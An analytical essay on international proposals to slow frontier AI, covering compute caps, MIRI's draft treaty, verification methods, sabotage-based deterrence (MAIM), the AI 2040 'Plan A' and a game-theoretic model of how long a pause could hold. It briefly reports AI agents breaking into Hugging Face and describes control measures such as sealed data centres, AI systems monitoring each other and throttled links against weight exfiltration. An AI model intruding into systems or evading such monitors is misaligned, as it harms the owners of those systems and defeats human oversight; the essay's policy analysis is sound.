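How much secret information is at risk depends on the method. Counting chips reveals where they are and roughly how much computing power a country has. Temporary access to code could reveal how a developer trains its models, which may be among its government's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site and have little contact with home until what they had learned was out of date.

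A sealed facility that outputs only "yes" or "no" answers exposes much less. A million answers a day would amount to 125 kilobytes, so leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 20,000 years. But a description of a valuable training method might fit in a few kilobytes, so the owner would have to control which questions the inspectors ask as well as how much data leaves the building. Transparency and security conflict especially strongly if armies and spies use the same data centres, which is why Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI chips on military sites.

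Inspectors will also raise false alarms. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of jobs a day. If it wrongly flagged one in a million, governments would face several suspected violations every day. A mismatch might come from a faulty chip, a software error or deliberate cheating, so a party that cheated could blame every discovery on a malfunction. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches and what further access to allow.

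### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments couldn't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports wide disagreement among experts about checks that depend on special hardware. The most optimistic thought two years and tens of millions of dollars would be enough to start large-scale production of the hardware, while the most pessimistic thought such checks between rival states were impossible.

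This range partly reflects different standards. Ansari argues that governments need hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals on a container of plutonium, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. The optimists' case is stronger by that standard, though inspectors would still have to visit and check the seals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board would start with developers' own reports and records protected by cryptography, because it would take years for new chips to replace enough of the old ones.

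## A draft treaty that would ban large training runs

Since at least 2023, researchers have been drafting treaties that might give inspectors the agreed rule they need. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a short draft that would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, including those already in use, and regulate any trained with more than 10^21. Members would meet every year in Geneva to revise these thresholds, and would negotiate over an inspection agency later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two related proposals, in which only a joint international laboratory could train models with more than 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP.

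In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed text so far for a fixed training cap. It has 15 articles, with reasons and precedents for most of them. It starts from a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Scher and his colleagues think that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt. The halt would last until researchers had years of success in making AI systems behave as intended, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models.

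Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so the draft bans things that inspectors can count. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The consultants of 1946 similarly treated unauthorised uranium mines as a "red light".

### A council of two

Any country could join, but the United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues reason that these two lead in AI and could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else. They estimate that a Chinese company might catch up only about six months after an American halt.

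The council would decide by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose new thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Each government would also run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learned. In a version of the text on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, an international agency would instead carry out the checks in data centres.

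Neither government could outvote the other, which removes one of Moscow's complaints about the Baruch Plan. But either could block an inspection on its own territory, or a ruling that it had broken the agreement. If one caught the other cheating, it would have to respond alone.

### How the numbers fit together

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight | Up to 7 days |
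| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Declare the run, show inspectors the code and data, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors | 7 days to 2 years |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |

The draft treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The paper assumes that each chip works with 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, or about 10^15 FLOP a second. At that rate, 16 undeclared chips could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but a banned run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years.

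The limit on post-training is much easier to break. Someone with two ordinary eight-chip servers and an open-weight model small enough to train on them could exceed 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks without owning anything they had to declare. The limit also applies to each run separately, so a developer could propose several runs of just under 10^23 FLOP, and inspectors would have to notice this and refuse them.

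Many existing models exceed the main cap. Scher and colleagues put the number at between 50 and 100 by mid-2025.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | A new run of this size |
|---|---|---|
| s1 (the fine-tuning only) | About 2.5 × 10^19 | Free |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Banned |
| gpt-oss-120B (an OpenAI open-weight model) | 5 × 10^24 | Banned |
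| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Banned |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. The ban would therefore apply to many start-ups as well as the largest companies.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how much a model could improve with an amount of training near the post-training limit. Its large gain in mathematics took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP of extra training, if the chips worked as efficiently as they had on V3. The actual figure was probably lower, because much of this training consists of generating answers, which chips do less efficiently. The limit might have narrowly blocked R1 or allowed it.

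### Why the draft also restricts research

A fixed cap on computing power fails if developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. Scher and colleagues use the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the largest safe undeclared cluster would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

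The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Monitored training runs could use only methods from an approved list, so inspectors who found a new method would have evidence that someone had broken the research rules. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal.

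Each country would need an agency that knew who the relevant researchers were, told them which research was prohibited and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The paper estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier models. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

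Two large governments could feasibly watch 5,000 people. This would catch a big company that ignored the ban but, as the authors admit, probably not a few people with a new idea and common hardware. The boundary would also be hard to draw, because a better way to train a model for chemistry may improve a chatbot too. The cap itself would help somewhat, since some of the most important improvements show their full value only in large models.

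The authors say they are "not excited" about restricting research, but think the halt would fail without it. This follows from their premises, because a country that accepted the cap but rejected the research rules would have to keep lowering the cap, and would soon face the problem of ordinary computers anyway.

### Do the precedents bear the weight?

Scher and colleagues claim only that precedents show their measures are feasible, not that the measures would work. Some of the precedents fit much better than others, even as evidence of feasibility.

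| Article | Rule | Main precedents cited | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nobody builds superintelligence | The NPT, and a ban on blinding laser weapons | Weak: the NPT let five states keep the bomb, and armies gave up little with blinding lasers |
| III | The council governs the agreement | The IAEA's board | Weak: the board can act without consensus |
| IV | Caps on training | The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, the 1922 naval treaty, START | Good for setting a number, but a kiloton doesn't become more powerful each year |
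| V | Owners declare and concentrate chips | START's lists of weapons sites, declared chemical weapons plants | Good for large data centres, weak for a few servers |
| VI | Inspectors watch chip production | The INF factory gates, the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Good: few factories make advanced chips |
| VII | Inspectors check how owners use chips | IAEA cameras and seals | Partial: a seal can't show what a chip is computing |
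| VIII–IX | Limits on research | American nuclear secrecy law, encryption controls, Asilomar | Weak |
| X | Challenge inspections | The Chemical Weapons Convention | Weak: the draft's version is easier to block |
| XII | Force against violators | The UN Charter, attacks on Iraqi and Iranian programmes | Partial: attacks have delayed programmes, but they don't establish a legal right |
| XV | Restrictions on leaving | Notice periods in earlier treaties | Weak: those treaties let a country keep its equipment |

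The difference in inspection rules matters most. Under the chemical treaty, only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop a challenge inspection. Under the draft, an inspection needs the consent of every council member, including the one to be inspected. The IAEA's board has 35 members and can find a country in breach by majority vote. The draft's council has two members and acts only by consensus, so it can't find either member in breach over that member's objection.

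The precedents for restricting research are poor. The American law of 1946 made nuclear weapons data secret from the moment it was created, but the government already controlled most of the work, and courts have never settled whether the government can apply the rule to private citizens. Encryption controls failed, and the biologists' pause of 1974 was short and narrow. A better precedent is a centre that foreign governments helped to set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. It suggests that paying AI researchers to do other work might achieve more than threatening them.

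The nuclear precedent does fit Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but couldn't easily join a treaty alongside China. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT either, yet it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. The paper suggests doing the same for chips.

### Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

Countries outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. This would give them a reason to join, since members could keep using chips under supervision. A country that broke the rules, or a non-member that seemed to be building superintelligence, would first face measures such as trade sanctions and visa bans.

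If those measures failed, or in an emergency, members could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". They could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A single government could act alone if it had credible evidence. It would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a ruling against itself.

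Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Treaty members could agree to read it more broadly, but a country that never signed would not have accepted that reading and might retaliate.

The draft also tries to stop members from withdrawing the way North Korea withdrew from the NPT. A departing member must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, and the others could still attack it later if it resumed dangerous work. This might restrain a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China giving up its chips to comply with a treaty it was leaving.

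A country that expelled the inspectors could also move quickly. Under the authors' assumptions, it could use 100,000 H100s to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three hours and one of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. By contrast, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to leave about a year for a response. The authors accept that destroying existing chips would leave much more time, but they prefer to preserve the benefits of using them. They mention, but do not adopt, the idea of each side installing a switch to disable the other's clusters.

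### Sabotage without a treaty

In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a looser arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, so each would threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. The threats would start with spying and cyberattacks and could escalate to missile strikes. MAIM would not cap compute. Its main red line is using a huge fleet of AI systems to do AI research without people.

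MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line comes too late and that foreigners can't see it clearly. A developer can automate its research a little at a time, so there may be no obvious moment to strike. Inspectors would help, but Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to let them in, and that threat isn't convincing until someone can see what the rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that progress of this kind is harder to observe than the plan's supporters admit.

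Sabotage may also fail to stop a project, because a developer can go back to a saved copy of its model. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

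Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts leave months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which is enough time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested the limit. Even a country that kept racing anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. They think many of the dangers that critics blame on MAIM come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM.

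The last reply is fair, but protecting AI projects could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers hardened their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and he and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart.

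Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough odds on the argument, with China as the country making the threats:

- China expects American superintelligence to leave it powerless: 70%
- If so, China attacks or sabotages American AI enough to delay it by six months: 60%
- If so, the United States backs down: 60%

These are one person's guesses, and they multiply to about 25%. He defines success as a delay of six months or quite possibly much longer, which is less ambitious than the MIRI draft's aim of a delay for as long as safety requires.

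The draft in effect keeps MAIM's threat of force but ties it to something inspectors can count. MIRI recommended this in April 2025, when it suggested drawing the line at chip factories and concentrations of computing power. Countries would have to give up most progress in general-purpose AI, which MAIM would allow. MIRI's doubts about sabotage also apply to its own draft. Registered chips in a few known places would be easier to destroy than hidden ones, but a violator could still keep copies of its model and start again elsewhere.

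### Objections and replies

Critics may object that the treaty would deprive the world of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep today's models, and that the technical body could permit larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. They concede that the halt would hurt industry and financial markets and that the United States would lose its lead. Whether the treaty is worth these losses depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks extinction is.

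Governments could also abuse their lists of researchers and their control over chips. The authors say the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That should persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon, but to someone who doesn't, the draft would mean decades of surveillance by two governments, one of them authoritarian, to guard against something that might not happen.

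MIRI acknowledges that the thresholds are guesses. It calls 10^24 FLOP a "gamble" that nobody could build superintelligence with that much training compute and the methods that existed before the agreement. It argues that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake. This supports a low cap, but a low cap is harder to enforce because the chips for a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would fit in a room. MIRI admits that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. The draft gives members 120 days to register all the clusters, but according to its appendix, the smallest are expected to take until the second year.

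The paper proposing the treaty argues against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear and there are more chips to find every year. Others would prefer a short pause in which AI systems did the safety research. The paper argues that this is doubtful because early systems may not be both good enough at the work and safe enough to trust with it.

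Governments had no wish to sign such an agreement in 2025, as the paper acknowledges. It suggests starting with joint declarations and secure communication lines between officials, then exchanging information about data centres and giving notice of large training runs, and only then negotiating the cap. The earlier steps would be useful even without a cap. But the paper also predicts that leaders will accept the full agreement once they understand the danger. This is the weakest part of its case, because leaders could take the danger seriously and still conclude that their own country should develop advanced AI first.

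### What a year of progress changes

Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it at once, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. MIRI imagined it taking effect one to two years later, a period that has now begun.

Better algorithms alone have probably not made the cap ineffective. If efficiency tripled in the past year, a run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP now achieves what took 3 × 10^24 in late 2025, about the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. Even if efficiency rose 16-fold, the highest annual rate that seems at all plausible, the same run would match one of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4 used. The largest runs had already passed 10^26 FLOP by late 2025, so the cap should still prevent a new frontier model for some time.

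The models that already exist are a bigger problem, because the draft lets people keep running them. In August 2025 its authors judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. They also wrote that governments would have to control inference as well as training if a model could do much of the work of AI development. Since then OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, and Dario Amodei has asked Congress to make developers wait before they use a new model to build the next one. Neither proves that AI can automate all AI research, but a treaty signed in 2027 would leave in use much more capable models than its authors had in mind.

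A model that helps with AI research is doing inference, so slow connections between groups of chips wouldn't stop it. Inspectors would need to know what the model was working on, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor that reliably. The 2023 draft avoided this difficulty by banning the possession and use of models above its cap as well as their training. Governments that returned to that rule would have to switch off models that millions of people use, and they still couldn't recall the open-weight ones.

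## A plan for a US–China ceiling that rises over time

MIRI's draft treaty would hold training below a fixed limit, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, relies on similar controls on chips but lets AI improve slowly under joint American and Chinese supervision. The forecasters who wrote it, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, call it Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. It tells a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview, Kokotajlo wants the extra decade so that researchers can learn to make AI safe and its benefits can spread before a few people control it.

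The American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other governments behave realistically and cheat when they would benefit. The plan therefore tests whether an agreement could work if Washington wanted one, but it isn't evidence that Washington will want one.

### From a deal in 2029 to a restart in 2040

| Date in the plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China reach an agreement, declare their chips and halt new training runs |
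| Early 2030s | Training resumes in audited data centres, under a ceiling on capability that rises in steps |
| 2035 | The ceiling stops rising, with AI at the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | Development restarts and leads to superintelligence |

The two governments would jointly control the output of the chip factories, trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Once training resumed, both governments would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Other countries could join in return for data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

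Companies would have to publish their algorithms and training code but would keep their model weights secret. Each government could then see what the other's developers were doing and ask for a ban on anything that looked dangerous. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes this because people could learn which research is frightening and stop doing it. Publication would also weaken the commercial motive for inventing better algorithms, since competitors could copy them at once.

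Most progress under the ceiling would come from adding chips, because the plan deliberately slows research on algorithms. A secret project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. More chips would also let developers use methods that are safer but less efficient, such as making models reason in text that people can read. MIRI's draft also restricts research, but it keeps training runs small, whereas the world's computing power grows throughout Plan A.

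During the pause starting in 2035, vast numbers of expert-level AI systems would work on making their successors safe. People would not have to trust these systems fully, because the systems would run in sealed data centres and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades.

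The authors considered a complete halt, which they call Plan S, and rejected it mainly because treaties end. The START agreements lasted about three decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted much less. A supplement to the plan gives an about 50% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years. That risk is a good reason to use the time during a slowdown well, but it also counts against Plan A, because the deal would have to last 11 years to reach the restart.

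### The chips that inspectors miss

Alexander reports that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. According to the plan's supplement on covert projects, if the United States enforced the deal competently, a Chinese effort that began a year in advance could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is roughly 0.5%.

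Half a percent of the world's computing power would be a lot in 2029. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of that year, so a hidden project might have a million. Running at 40% of peak speed, the project could finish a training run at MIRI's cap in 42 minutes. It would draw about 560 megawatts if its chips were as efficient as Nvidia's B200, and in one branch of the scenario China hides its project under a hydroelectric dam.

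Since Plan A can't ensure that every secret training run stays small, it relies on the hidden project having perhaps a two-hundredth of the world's computing power, which would make its research slow. The authors calculate that the project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which is another reason they want to finish by about 2040.

That calculation would no longer hold if someone found a much better algorithm. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers who publish everything will probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He proposed making it a crime to share such knowledge and placing officials from each country in the other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know about any such method, and either could run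 it in secret.

Supporters of the plan also reply, in the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, that sudden leaps that work with far less compute than the frontier have been rare, and that they would worry more if the plan greatly increased the effort going into finding them. It might, because from 2035 the plan would have up to billions of AI systems as able as top scientists. Auditors would control what the declared systems worked on, but not what any systems in a hidden project worked on. The evidence that many algorithmic gains reach their full value only in large models is more reassuring.

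### Why cheating is supposed not to pay

Hidden chips would bring little advantage as long as declared chips far outnumbered them. Declared chips would be hard to misuse because auditors would watch them and, under the plan, each would eventually contain software that lets either government stop it from running.

A government could still throw out the auditors and use its declared chips openly. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reproduces passages that propose deterring this through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips there to keep them out of American hands. The United States would likewise destroy its chips in Mongolia. Neither side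 could expect to keep the chips it had gained under the deal, so ending it would bring little benefit.

This solves a problem that MIRI's draft treaty leaves open, which is that a country could withdraw, keep its chips and ignore the duty to disable them. But it requires a government to blow up some of its most valuable property within hours, and its rival to believe that it would. It could also give an advantage to a country with hidden chips, because if both sides destroyed nearly all the chips they had declared, a secret million might become the largest collection in the world. Partly for this reason, the plan would have both countries keep agreed reserves, which would have to be large enough to outweigh any chips that inspectors had missed.

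### Surveillance and the end of new open-weight models

Critics have called the chip rules a "global panopticon". In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares them to American controls on addictive medicines. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, much as drug factories and pharmacies do. He guesses that the chip industry's regulatory burden would go from about average among American industries to the 95th percentile, and that prices might rise by a few percent. As far as he knows, none of these critics objected when the Trump administration included customer checks in its January 2026 export rules.

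Ordinary phones and laptops would stay unregulated at first. The plan estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and laptops, which nobody could do secretly. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, governments might have to limit it with tradable permits or require chips that can't train AI.

Alexander is persuasive about chips, but he says the plan would also confine AI-driven industrial growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, so that neither country could outgrow the other or hide a weapons programme. Inspecting the fastest-growing part of the economy would be much more intrusive than regulating a few chip factories.

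He concedes that the ban on training new open-weight models, which would begin after 2030, is a real loss of freedom, though people could keep the models they already had. The authors have two main reasons for the ban. First, a covert project could download a strong model and start from there, and without a deal they expect only two months to pass between AI at the level of top experts and superintelligence. Second, users can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model, and a model without safeguards could help terrorists design biological weapons.

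Publishing the algorithms is meant to make up for the loss. Any company with enough chips could build a model like the leader's, and the authors predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Alexander doubts that this would work as well as they hope. A less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens, and he thinks they would obey such an order from the United States. He suspects that open-weight models may disappear anyway, since the latest cost over $100 million to train and a model of 2030 might cost $10 billion.

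### Evidence that people have to interpret

A further objection is that chips and sensors only produce evidence, which officials have to interpret. They would have to judge whether a gap in the records was an accounting error, and whether to believe a company's argument that its next model is safe. In the plan's own appendix of possible disasters, the monitoring mostly works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or officials approve a model because they want it to succeed.

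The plan's defenders can answer that its incentives don't depend on anyone's good character, which is true of counting chips but less true of judging safety. Anyone who cheats on chip counts loses, whatever the officials are like. A rising ceiling also requires more safety judgements than a fixed cap. Inspectors enforcing a cap check whether someone exceeded a number, while the governments in Plan A must agree that the next level is safe each time they raise the ceiling. The failures over North Korea and the Krasnoyarsk radar came after the evidence had been gathered, and that evidence was simpler than the evidence on whether a higher ceiling is safe.

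### Do more chips make a collapse worse?

Chips would accumulate during a slowdown, so if the deal broke down, developers could turn all of them to research at once. The race would then be faster than the one the deal had interrupted. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve itself, has made this criticism of Plan A.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, acknowledges the danger. In a supplement, he argues that building more data centres is right only if fast progress early in the deal brings large benefits and both verification and the mutual destruction of chips are reliable. These conditions are demanding, because nobody has tried the mutual destruction of chips and much of the verification equipment is still being designed. A rival version would severely restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. One participant in the discussion of the announcement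 thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Having fewer chips would reduce the danger, but hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total and become more useful every year as algorithms improved.

### Gan's estimate of how long a pause could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a November preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a model based on the worry about accumulating chips. It models how long one country would have to respond if two countries had paused and the other secretly started again.

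In the main example the follower is six months behind the leader, but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. It gets about 81% of its initial progress from copying the leader, and the closer it comes, the less there is left to copy. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is the lead multiplied by

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If the follower gains four times as much from copying as from its own work, it needs about twice the original lead.

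Suppose both countries pause but keep building data centres, so that compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but a follower would need less time to close it the later it started cheating. It would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two.

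Monitoring has to catch the cheat within that time. If inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond, then

chance of catching the cheat in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Gan gives each outcome a value for each country. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. A country caught cheating ends up in the open race, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or 32%. This requires m × w to be at least 0.383. But monitoring reduces the value of restraint to each country by 27 × m, and restraint is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept a monitoring rate m above about 0.056 a month. At that rate they need at least 6.9 months of warning. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months, and from then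 on the monitoring needed to deter cheating takes away more value than the agreement adds.

| Case | Response time needed | Cooperation can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
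| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 months, but it catches up in 4.4 | Never |

Cooperation in the half-cost case holds until the game stops applying at month 31.8. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheat could not catch up before the scheduled restart. But Plan A's pause lasts five years, and extending Gan's curve suggests that even cheap monitoring would stop being enough after about three. Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader reacts slowly. In the base case, it ends at month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its own programme.

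These dates are illustrations. Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost without evidence, and took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so the model is not an independent check on the plan's assumptions. The monitoring cost covers only resources. It leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn something useful for an attack, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating a bad bet, but a government that cheated anyway would still escape detection about two times in three.

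The result also depends on what counts as winning. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day of the pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, 3.6 months after restarting on schedule. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If governments believed that a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in the scenario Gan starts from, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused even if the follower cheated. Its threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made a race less deadly, and cooperation could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

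Gan's cheater also restarts its entire research programme, whereas Plan A focuses on a project with half a percent of the world's chips. A programme on Gan's scale would have to use declared data centres, where auditors should notice it much sooner than the model's average of 31 months at the start of the pause. This makes Plan A look safer than the table suggests.

The common ceiling, though, would make the pause that follows less stable. By 2035, published algorithms and equal limits should have brought the two countries close together, and Gan finds that agreements between equals are the hardest to keep, because a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. If a 12-month lead is decisive, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if a six-month lead is enough, cooperation can't start. But China has more reason to accept a deal that lets it catch up than one that keeps it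 behind, as Baruch's plan would have kept the Soviet Union.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, a phrase quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). The two governments are talking about AI, but not yet about a slowdown. Presidents Trump and Xi held summits in May and September 2026. After the second, Washington announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two presidents were together again in Shenzhen in November, where the agreement that Sputnik reported concerned nuclear risks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected a pause.

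A hotline and a series of meetings are useful first steps, and arms control has often begun with less, but neither limits AI training or allows inspections. American chip policy is also moving away from the plan. The plan would give China a say over who receives Nvidia's products, while the United States is tightening its efforts to keep them from Chinese companies.

Alexander replies that nobody expects governments to adopt Plan A now. In the scenario it stays politically impossible until 2028 or 2029, when the danger has become too obvious to ignore. That may be right, but waiting has drawbacks. Plan A suggests that China would be less interested in a deal if the United States lost its lead, and that a covert project would be more dangerous if the deal began after AI had automated much of AI research.

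The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has proposed a more limited alternative called "safety in parallel". The two governments would work on safety side by side, without a common ceiling or foreign auditors in their data centres. A government that rejects a pause could still agree to this, but it would do nothing to stop either country from racing. In Gan's model, matched safety research lengthens a pause by more than six months, but only when both countries have already paused and each can check that the other is doing the research.
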